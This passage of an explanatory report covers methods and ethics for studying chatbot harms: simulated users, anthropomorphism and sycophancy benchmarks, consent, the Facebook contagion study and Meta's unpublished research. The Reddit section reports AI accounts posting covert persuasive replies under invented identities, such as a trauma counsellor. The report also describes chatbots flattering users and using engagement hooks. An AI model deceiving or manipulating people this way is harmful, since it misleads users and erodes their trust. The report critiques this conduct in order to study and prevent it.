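
### Life outside the conversation

Without such follow-up, logs don't show what users do after the conversation. A user who replies "perfect, I'll send this" may decide not to send it, and one who argues with the chatbot may later take its advice. Users can also thank a chatbot for an answer they don't believe. Logs are therefore poor evidence of overreliance, which depends on what people do, and only indirect evidence of overtrust.

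Logs also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night might otherwise have called a friend, or might have had nobody to call. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In its study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

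Users' own reports can fill some of these gaps. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user said that near-daily chats had taken time away from sleep, schoolwork and seeing other people. The company's log would record the hours of use but not the activities they replaced.

People who leave are the hardest to study from logs. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected, grieved and quit entirely. A weekly rate such as OpenAI's covers only active users, so it would fall if an update drove away many attached users. The update would look like an improvement whether they left relieved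 or distraught. To find out how they felt, the company would have to contact them after they left.

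## Simulated users in place of human participants

A study with people can be out of date before it ends. The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, for example, used a version of GPT-4o that was more than a year old. Developers therefore often replace participants with simulated users, language models that play the human side of a conversation. An automated test can run thousands of conversations whenever a new model appears, and other teams can repeat it cheaply. It also exposes nobody to harm. A language model can play a lonely teenager or someone in a mental health crisis, but recruiting such people to talk to a chatbot that might hurt them would be hard to justify.

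In their paper on interaction harms, Ibrahim and colleagues accept simulated conversations as a way to study these harms, provided researchers check the results against real users. Researchers need separate evidence that an automated score accurately measures what the model does, that it predicts how people perceive the model, and that it predicts what happens to them, because each of these could be true without the next.

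### How an automated test works

AnthroBench, a test developed largely at Google DeepMind, measures how often a chatbot behaves like a person. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose 14 behaviours in four groups:

| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, use of "I" or "we" |
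| Claims to have inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, senses |
| Building a relationship | Empathy, validation, relating to the user's experiences, calling the user a friend or partner |

The researchers wrote 120 opening messages, such as a question about what the chatbot most enjoyed doing as a child. A language model adapted each one to eight scenarios, including planning a trip and recovering from burnout, which gave 960 conversations. The tested chatbot replied to the opening message, and a simulated user then continued the conversation until the chatbot had replied five times. The researchers instructed the simulated user to be brief and casual and not to flatter the chatbot.

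Three other language models then read each of the chatbot's 4,800 messages and label the behaviours in it. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three find it. (For first-person pronouns, a simple word count is enough.)

Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024, had similar profiles. Each validated the user's feelings or opinions in more than half of its messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that scored only that reply would have missed those appearances.

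### Measuring what the model does

To check the labels, Ibrahim's team had people rate 924 of the exchanges. The AI graders mostly agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but for some behaviours that is a low standard. Human raters agreed on whether a message showed empathy only 56% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from random answers. They agreed 96% of the time about explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user, but mainly because such references were rare and raters nearly always answered "no". The labels are more dependable for concrete claims, such as having had a childhood, than for empathy, which makes up much of a chatbot's profile.

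Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, *EUDAIMONIA*, from messages that people really sent. They searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, for opening messages that led the chatbot to break one of their rules for healthy social behaviour. Among other things, the rules forbid flattery, invented personal details, offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company, and "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation for no good reason. The benchmark has 969 messages: 322 real ones and 647 rewrites of real ones by language models. Each message comes with the rules it tends to make chatbots break, for a total of 3,147 checks, and Claude Opus 4.6 grades the replies.

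Of the 26 models tested, Grok-3 broke the rules most often, in 67.3% of checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke them least often, in 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra (19.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (28.6%) did worse than Grok-4.7 despite scoring higher on general ability. These rates do not measure how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour, because the researchers selected messages that provoke it.

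The ranking of models is more reliable than the measured rates of each behavior. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same replies, the models came out in nearly the same order. But GPT-5.4 found engagement hooks in 79% of the relevant replies, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49%. Claude agreed with human raters about flattery 70% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 90% of the time. In a small test, slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict in 22% of comparisons. A developer can use such a benchmark to check whether a new model flatters users more than the last one, but should not publicly claim that the model flatters them in an exact percentage of replies.

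Models can also do well on the opening message and badly later. Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on 229 longer WildChat conversations. Each model replied to every user message, but the earlier replies it saw were ChatGPT's. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31% of checks on opening messages and 65% in the longer conversations, while GPT-4o stayed close to 40% in both. However, the users had been answering ChatGPT, so they could not respond to the tested model's replies. A simulated user can, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

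### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Raters gave AnthroBench's simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the chatbots 3.47. They did not rate real users for comparison, so the score is evidence that the messages sounded human but not that people would have written them.

Direct comparisons have found large differences between simulated and real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Better instructions did not make its messages hard to tell from real ones, though retraining the model helped. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators gave more positive feedback than people did. They were also too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so the AI systems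 succeeded more often with them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulators were poor at reproducing the communication problems that real users cause.

Simulators represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. The tested system's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

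Most of this research is about whether users complete a task, which is closer to usability than to risk. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Xindi Huang (2026) studied how often users dispute what a chatbot tells them, which is more relevant to overreliance. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's position, and compared the user's real reply with one written by GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

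| What the chatbot did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed a position that an AI grader judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly objected when the chatbot disagreed with them. The simulator objected mostly to the chatbot's errors, and often disputed the belief it was itself supposed to hold. Another OpenAI model and two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like real users, but, like the simulator, they objected more when the chatbot was wrong. They also objected more often overall than real users did.

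A simulator that corrects the chatbot's errors is a serious problem for any simulated study of overreliance, because people overrely when they fail to recognise a mistake. It would make a misleading chatbot look safe. Telling GPT-6 Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown made it less likely to correct the beliefs it was supposed to hold, but it still disputed mistaken challenges about as often.

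### Predicting how people perceive the model

Unlike most developers of automated tests, Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,101 people. Each person talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, assigned at random. The researchers instructed one version to present itself as sentient and embodied, express emotions, form friendships, and accept if a user invited it for a run. They instructed the other not to say "I", show empathy or claim feelings.

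Participants then answered four items from the Godspeed anthropomorphism questionnaire. The human-like version averaged 4.00 out of 5 and the plain one 3.25. Participants also described the chatbot in their own words, and a program estimated how well human pronouns would fit those descriptions. People saw the human-like version as more human by that measure too.

The experiment shows that a chatbot seems more human to its users when it displays far more of the 14 behaviours. Because the behaviours were all changed at once, it cannot show which ones caused the effect. It also compared two extremes, so it does not show that people would notice the much smaller differences between commercial chatbots. Researchers would need to test several versions with scores in between to find out.

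The ratings are also hard to interpret. Even the version that denied having an inner life averaged 3.23 on the unconscious-to-conscious item, slightly above the midpoint. Some people may have taken "conscious" to mean only that it seemed alert.

The experiment did not measure harm, such as participants believing false statements, revealing secrets or following bad advice. In the experiments on trust, human-likeness had a modest effect that varied with the cue, so a high AnthroBench score is weak evidence that users will overtrust a chatbot.

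### Predicting what happens to people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) argues that graders need to know who is asking, because the same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Its example is a fitness plan that includes eating less, which may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

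GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and financial questions that contained no personal details. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the same replies with and without a profile, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

| What the grader knew about the user | GPT-5 (health / finance) | Claude Sonnet 4 (health / finance) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (health / finance) |
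|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 4.6 | 5.1 / 4.9 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.4 / 5.8 | 5.1 / 5.4 | 5.3 / 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.5 / 4.9 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 3.0 / 3.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell by about two points, although the replies were identical. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the chatbot could adapt its advice. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the scores from a grader without the profile.

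The study is good evidence that automated grades depend on the information given to the grader. It is weaker evidence that the lower grades are right, because the researchers did not compare them with experts' judgments. A model given details of someone's debts and illnesses might give lower grades to almost any advice.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same grading method to real conversations. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whose donated ChatGPT histories included 15,555 conversations about health. Without background information, the AI grader rated 21 to 26% of these as high-risk, depending on the country. Giving the grader what users had revealed in earlier conversations raised the share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Real users therefore do mention circumstances that change the grade, but often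 in a different conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as measures of risk rather than actual harm, because the grader was a language model, not a clinician.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated participants can predict what people do with a chatbot's answer. They repeated an earlier experiment with language models as the participants. Each participant saw the start of an answer, worded with more or less certainty, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The table gives the share who relied on the answer for college mathematics.

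| Wording of the answer | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Moderately certain | 59% | 9% | 3% | 95% |
| Uncertain | 15% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Two of these models almost never relied on the answer, and the third nearly always did. Wang and Hu's best substitute, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also predicted the differences between school subjects less accurately than assuming there were none. They tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do better. Until someone shows that one does, researchers should not use simulated participants to estimate how often people overrely.

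Whether a benchmark of chatbot behaviour can predict harm depends on which behaviours it scores. Huang and colleagues say that EUDAIMONIA measures precursors of harm, which they identified from lawsuits, research on human relationships and wider public concern. Trials with people support some of its rules better than others. Sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a relationship, but relationship-seeking chatbots had no measurable effect on emotional health. EUDAIMONIA's overall rate nevertheless counts every check equally. About 18% of the checks concern artificially human speech, such as pretended hesitation, and only 8% concern deferring to users who are wrong, so a developer could improve the overall rate considerably by removing filler words such as "um".

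Researchers could choose better weights by measuring a chatbot's behaviour and its effects in the same conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages and measured how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with a group that only read information cards. This design can distinguish a chatbot that often uses manipulative cues with little effect from one that rarely uses them but is effective when it does.

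## Ethics review, consent and deception in studies that risk harm

Researchers studying whether a chatbot misleads people may have to let it mislead some participants. In the Penn State experiment on health advice, for example, some participants read that ginger treats cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. A participant with cancer who believed this could have come to serious harm. Using simulated users avoids this risk, but their behavior is a poor measure of how often real people overrely on chatbots.

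Participants normally protect themselves by deciding whether to take part in a study, for which they need to know its purpose and risks. But people who know that a chatbot will give them wrong answers will check more carefully than usual, so the study will underestimate overreliance. Misinformation research has the same problem. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, researchers sometimes tell participants that a study is about news in general and reveal only afterwards that it was about fake news.

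### How researchers limit the risk

People can consent to a study without knowing everything about it. Researchers can tell participants in the consent form that they will explain some details later, or ask them to agree in advance to being misled. Researchers can also warn participants that the AI makes mistakes. This may make participants a little more careful, but many commercial chatbots carry a similar warning, so it need not make the study unrealistic.

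Meyer's *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment* lists four conditions under which an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States can approve a study with reduced consent or none. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, it must not harm participants' rights or welfare, it must be impracticable to run with full consent, and researchers must inform participants afterwards where appropriate. A later revision added a condition about identifiable data. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in ordinary daily life. Giving participants a wrong answer about chemotherapy may exceed that level, unlike a wrong answer about a film costume.

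After deceiving participants, researchers debrief them by explaining what was hidden and why, and correcting any false advice. A general note that "some answers were wrong" is inadequate, because people sometimes go on believing a claim after learning that its source was unreliable. Listing each false claim the participant saw, with the right answer and a source, is safer. Researchers should do this as soon as they have measured the effect, since participants who drop out may never see a debriefing at the end. Some effects are also hard to reverse. For example, a debriefing may not restore a friendship that a participant ended with encouragement from a flattering chatbot.

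Participants should be able to withdraw their data after debriefing, although this can distort the results. If 30 of 100 people accept a planted error and 10 of those 30 withdraw out of embarrassment, the measured rate falls from 30% to 22% (20 of 90). Researchers can't keep the withdrawn answers, but they can report how many people withdrew from each group.

Longer trials need stopping rules, which set in advance how much harm will end the trial or remove a participant from it. The rule for ending a trial should compare participants with a control group. In the British study of personal advice from GPT-4o, for example, a rule without that comparison could have stopped the trial over a decline that was just as common in the control group, who discussed hobbies. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If researchers test for a difference four times at the usual 5% threshold, a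 harmless chatbot has about a 13% chance of failing at least once, so they usually require stronger evidence at early checks. A small pilot can reveal other dangers before the trial begins, as one did by showing that Google DeepMind's model escalated emotional conversations.

### Who has to seek review

The Common Rule, the main set of US regulations on research with people, covers studies that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Similar rules apply to research that supports an application to the Food and Drug Administration to market a product, which could include a therapy chatbot. Many universities require IRB review of all research on people, whoever funds it.

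A company that uses its own money to study its own users usually falls outside these federal rules, except in Maryland, where state law extends them to privately funded research. A chatbot company can therefore make its product more flattering for millions of people without seeking approval, while a professor who wants to test the same change on 100 students needs it. Meyer objects that such changes face obstacles only when somebody tries to learn from them and publish the result.

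### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main page of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested whether emotions spread through text alone. Earlier research had suggested that happy posts make readers envious and resentful rather than happy.

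Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time a person in one group loaded their feed, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability of 10% to 90%, depending on the person's user number. It left out negative posts for a second group in the same way, and a similar proportion of posts at random for two control groups. People could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

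The researchers then counted emotional words in what people wrote themselves. The table gives the difference from the control group in percentage points, with the effect in standard deviations (*d*) in brackets.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 (*d* = 0.02) |

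The largest change was one fewer positive word per 1,000. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so at that rate an average person would write one fewer positive word every five weeks. Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that this is trivial. They calculated that on a network as large as Facebook, even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

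It is also unclear whether anybody felt worse. Meyer points out that people may only have matched the tone of their feed, as they might hold back a complaint when everyone else is cheerful. But a tiny average effect does not rule out serious harm to a few people. The only stated requirement for inclusion was using Facebook in English, so the sample probably included teenagers and people with depression.

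According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics' two main complaints were that users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the study. Kramer and colleagues had written that accepting the company's Data Use Policy counted as informed consent, but users who accepted it when they opened an account could not have known about this experiment or declined to take part.

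The study had no outside review because of how the researchers divided the work. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, ran the experiment and analysed the data. Guillory and Hancock, then both at Cornell University, helped design it and write the paper. Cornell's IRB decided that the project fell outside its authority because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. The paper's editor at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) instead said that Cornell had approved the use of a "pre-existing dataset". Meyer finds that description disingenuous because the academics had helped plan the data collection, but thinks Cornell was probably right that it had no duty to review the study. Under federal guidance, that duty depends on whether a university's own staff obtain the data or the consent.

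In July 2014, PNAS published an expression of concern about a Facebook study it had published. The editor-in-chief wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so. The editor considered it "a matter of concern" that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of consent and freedom to opt out. PNAS did not retract the paper.

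Meyer argues that an IRB could reasonably have judged the experiment's risk minimal, because Facebook constantly adjusts the feed and advertisers and charities play on people's emotions every day. But Meyer thinks the IRB should still have required Facebook to tell users something about the study, let them decline to take part, and debrief them afterward. Meyer also acknowledges a weakness in the minimal-risk argument. As companies manipulate people more in daily life, researchers can also manipulate them more without exceeding that standard.

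Meyer and Christopher Chabris (2015) made a broader case against what they call the "A/B illusion", the tendency to object to an experiment but not to an untested change. They argue that comparing two versions without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one on everyone based on intuition. This is persuasive when a company does not know which version is better and would release one of them anyway. For instance, a trial to measure harm from OpenAI's sycophantic update would have exposed far fewer people than the release did. The argument does not justify planting errors, because no company would otherwise put them in its product.

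### Company review boards after the backlash

*Misjudgements will drive social trials underground*, published in *Nature* in July 2014, defended the value of such research and warned that companies might hide it. Facebook responded publicly by describing its review process. In *Research review at Facebook*, Jackman (2016) wrote that the process includes employee training and set steps for evaluating proposals, and that experts from outside the company had contributed to it. Jackman told *MIT Technology Review*, in *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*, that the process was largely a response to feedback.

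Members of an internal board have a conflict of interest because they work for the company whose product they are judging. Outsiders who advise the company on how to design its review process do not thereby get a vote on a particular study. University boards can have conflicts of interest too, but the Common Rule requires at least one member with no other connection to the institution. Companies that want independent review can pay a commercial IRB for it.

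For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Interviewees said the lack of formal ethics review in companies and non-profits was an obstacle to studies with people, especially risky ones. One non-profit manager got around this by funding students at universities. Survey respondents rated ethics compliance as a barrier at 1.0 on average, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), compared with 2.6 for lack of time. Technical researchers rated ethics compliance at 1.6, compared with 0.67 among sociotechnical researchers, who do more studies with people, so review may seem more daunting to researchers with less experience of it.

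It is hard to tell whether the backlash made companies more careful or more secretive, because outsiders cannot see unpublished experiments. Facebook's published process is evidence of more care, at least on paper. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies seldom publish their user tests, but this may have been just as true before 2014. Companies still publish some large studies, including OpenAI's analysis of emotional conversations with ChatGPT. They could have become more careful about the studies they publish while becoming more secretive about the rest.

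Keeping experiments secret would not address the public's main objection, which is a lack of transparency. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users value transparency most in social media experiments. Fewer users chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research or its effects.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

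Swiss law regulates research by topic, not by funding. Cantonal committees review studies of disease and the human body under the Human Research Act, and university rules largely govern other studies. At the University of Lucerne, according to its *Ethics Board* page, a study outside the Act needs review if it affects the body or causes mental stress, and review is otherwise optional. At the University of Zurich, the faculty committee that considered the Reddit experiment could only give advice. A US IRB, by contrast, can block a study under its authority.

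In April 2024 a Zurich researcher asked an ethics committee to review a plan for four studies of whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called one of them, which would use chatbots in online forums, "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules.

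The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed use of AI. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post. Another model picked the best, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

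The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a model from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Who or what wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
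|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Forum members | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies did much better than people's, but personalisation, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference. Two problems weaken the comparison with people. First, the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had been deleted. Second, the accounts invented life stories. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the false identities. People who told the same lies might also have earned more deltas, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's skill from the effect of the lies.

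The moderators learned of the study only after it ended. They complained that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. 404 Media found that the model's instructions for profiling users contained a false statement that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers argued that people on this forum ask others to challenge their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that a team member had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid participants who knew researchers were watching, and may have revealed little about persuasion in ordinary life. The team also argued that the results would help platforms defend themselves against malicious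 bots.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained how a committee might assess such claims. Before allowing a study without consent, Hurst would check that its risks are those of daily life, that no other method would work, and that the knowledge is worth it. Participants must learn the truth as soon as possible and be able to remove their data. Researchers who work within a community also need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school's administration before studying its pupils.

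By these standards, the defence is weakest on risk. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably disqualified the study from the low-risk category. The check on every comment does not help the researchers' case, because it means someone on the team read the false identities and allowed them. Other critics were concerned about the forum itself. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

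The claim that no other method would work is more convincing. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, but such a test can't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds. A better alternative might have been to ask members months ahead whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments, and to reply only to those who agreed. Those members might have become more suspicious, though this would probably have faded. The researchers would still have needed permission from the moderators, who say they would have refused.

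The moderators asked the university to prevent publication, arguing that publishing would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. The committee's chair replied that the committee had no legal power to prevent it. The university considered the insights important and the risks minimal, so it thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators said the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university later said that this person had left before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible.

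The moderators told their members about the study in late April 2025, and widespread criticism followed. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The university then said that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It is unclear how much the criticism and the legal threat each influenced that decision. The researchers also issued a fuller apology. Copies of the draft remain online, but the findings have not gone through a journal's review.

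### People whom studies leave out

Many researchers screen out minors and people in distress. This protects them from harm during the study but can make a dangerous product look safe. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 2% of whom are vulnerable, and it harms 10% of the vulnerable users and 0.1% of the rest. It would harm 2,000 vulnerable people and 980 others, or 2,980 in total. Researchers who excluded vulnerable people from their trial would find a rate of 0.1% and estimate 1,000 cases, about a third of the true number.

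Consent rules can also distort a sample. US researchers generally need a parent's permission to study a child. A teenager who hides their use of a romantic chatbot from their parents is unlikely to ask for that permission, so a study of such use will mostly recruit teenagers whose parents already know.

The least risky way to include vulnerable people is to study what they already do. The analysis of 19 people's delusional conversations, for example, exposed nobody to anything new, but it had no comparison group.

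A randomised trial can provide this comparison without making anyone's chatbot worse. Researchers can take people who already use a product and give half of them a safer version, for example one that flatters less or suggests a break after an hour. If fewer people in that half become lonely or depressed, the ordinary version was probably doing some harm. The trial is justified only while there is real doubt about which version is better, and it has to be large. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share who get worse. Few universities could recruit that many vulnerable users, but a chatbot company could, and an outside board could review the plan.

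When researchers need to test something new, they can proceed in stages, starting with short sessions and healthy adults. They would include people at higher risk only if the early results were reassuring, with a clinician available and a stricter stopping rule. For studies of teenagers or psychiatric patients, they could first ask schools, clinics and former patients to comment on the design, much as Hurst recommends for communities. Field studies depend on such partnerships, and one researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues estimated that these studies might take ten times as long and still be smaller.

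Studying people in distress also creates a conflict between privacy and safety. If the data are fully anonymous, nobody can help a participant who tells the chatbot about a plan for suicide. A trial with such participants would need someone to watch for emergencies, and it would need to keep contact details that a clinician can use but the analysts cannot see. Researchers should tell participants about this before they start, even if it makes some of them less candid.

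## Why findings go unpublished

A study that passes ethics review and finds harm may still go unpublished. Readers can't allow for a study they have never heard of the way they can allow for the weaknesses of a published one. Companies have the users and the data, but publishing could lose them money or lawsuits. University researchers are usually free to publish but often can't afford the research.

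### How missing studies mislead readers

Suppose researchers run 20 studies of whether chatbots harm people, and half of them find harm. If 80% of the reassuring studies and 20% of the adverse ones appear in print, readers will see this (the figures are invented):

| | Studies run | Studies published |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 10 | 8 |
| Adverse | 10 | 2 |
| Share that are adverse | 50% | 20% |

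Each of the ten published studies may be honest and well designed. The distortion arises because the two kinds of study are published at different rates, not simply because some are withheld. If 20% of each kind appeared, readers would have only four studies, but half of them would be adverse.

Companies do publish some unflattering results. OpenAI helped report that heavy chatbot users fared worse, and Anthropic reported that users gave some of the riskier conversations higher ratings. But two adverse studies also appear in the earlier example, and readers cannot tell how biased the published record is without knowing how many other studies exist.

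Universities may have the opposite bias. Journals tend to prefer striking results to null ones, so an academic who finds that a chatbot has no effect on loneliness may not bother to write it up. The two biases may not cancel out, because companies and universities often study different products and harms.

### What discourages companies

Much of a company's user research belongs to product teams, whose work ends with a decision about the product. If a researcher finds that users miss a chatbot's mistakes, the team decides whether to change the design, then starts on the next release. Writing a paper would take weeks and bring the team little credit. Findings can therefore stay private without anybody deciding to hide them. OpenAI described its A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update only after it had withdrawn the update.

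An adverse finding may also call for a change that costs the company money. A former Meta data scientist told a jury in August 2026 that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder for teenagers by default, because of its effect on core metrics. About two teenagers in a thousand used the reminder (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). This is one witness's account, and it concerns a rejected proposal rather than a suppressed study. But a company that publishes evidence of a harm will find it harder to defend leaving the product unchanged.

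Research can also become evidence in court. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Social media companies have often ended cases before that stage by invoking Section 230, a law that protects them from liability for what their users post. But in two cases against Meta, the courts allowed claims about the design of its products to proceed. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, iAfrica reports, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a woman's mental health. She won $6 million, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs won both cases because of discovery.

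In *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) concludes from the verdicts that researchers' work "can become a liability". AI companies may be more exposed than social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* points out that a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so the company probably cannot claim to be a neutral host of other people's content. If it cannot, more lawsuits would reach discovery.

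But avoiding research is legally risky too. US courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed, and a company that found a harm and fixed it can cite that in its defense. A company is in the worst position if it knew about a harm and did nothing. The threat of lawsuits therefore discourages research most where researchers doubt that managers will act on the results.

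TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the company's researchers had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to. The article also quotes Kate Blocker on "a significant gap in research" about how chatbots affect child development. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies have not run such studies or have not released them.

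Two further reasons for withholding research are partly legitimate. The first is privacy, since publishing people's conversations would expose them. But privacy does not justify withholding totals or error rates. For example, OpenAI could have published the error rates of its classifier for emotional attachment without revealing anything about any user.

The second reason is the fear that outsiders will misread the results. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal, because a famous leak had shown that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The press does make such mistakes. One article on the film-question experiments combined figures from different studies as if they came from one. But readers could find that mistake because the researchers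 had published the full results. Readers are more likely to misread a leaked slide that comes without its methods.

### Project Mercury

The best-documented case of a company allegedly suppressing a user study concerns Facebook rather than a chatbot. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), Meta began Project Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, well-being and everyday social contact. Its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. Internal documents said that people who stopped using it for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", but Meta did not publish the result.

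It became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. The districts' lawyers filed a brief that quoted Meta documents obtained through discovery. The table lists the main allegations, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), beside replies from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

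| | School districts' allegation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
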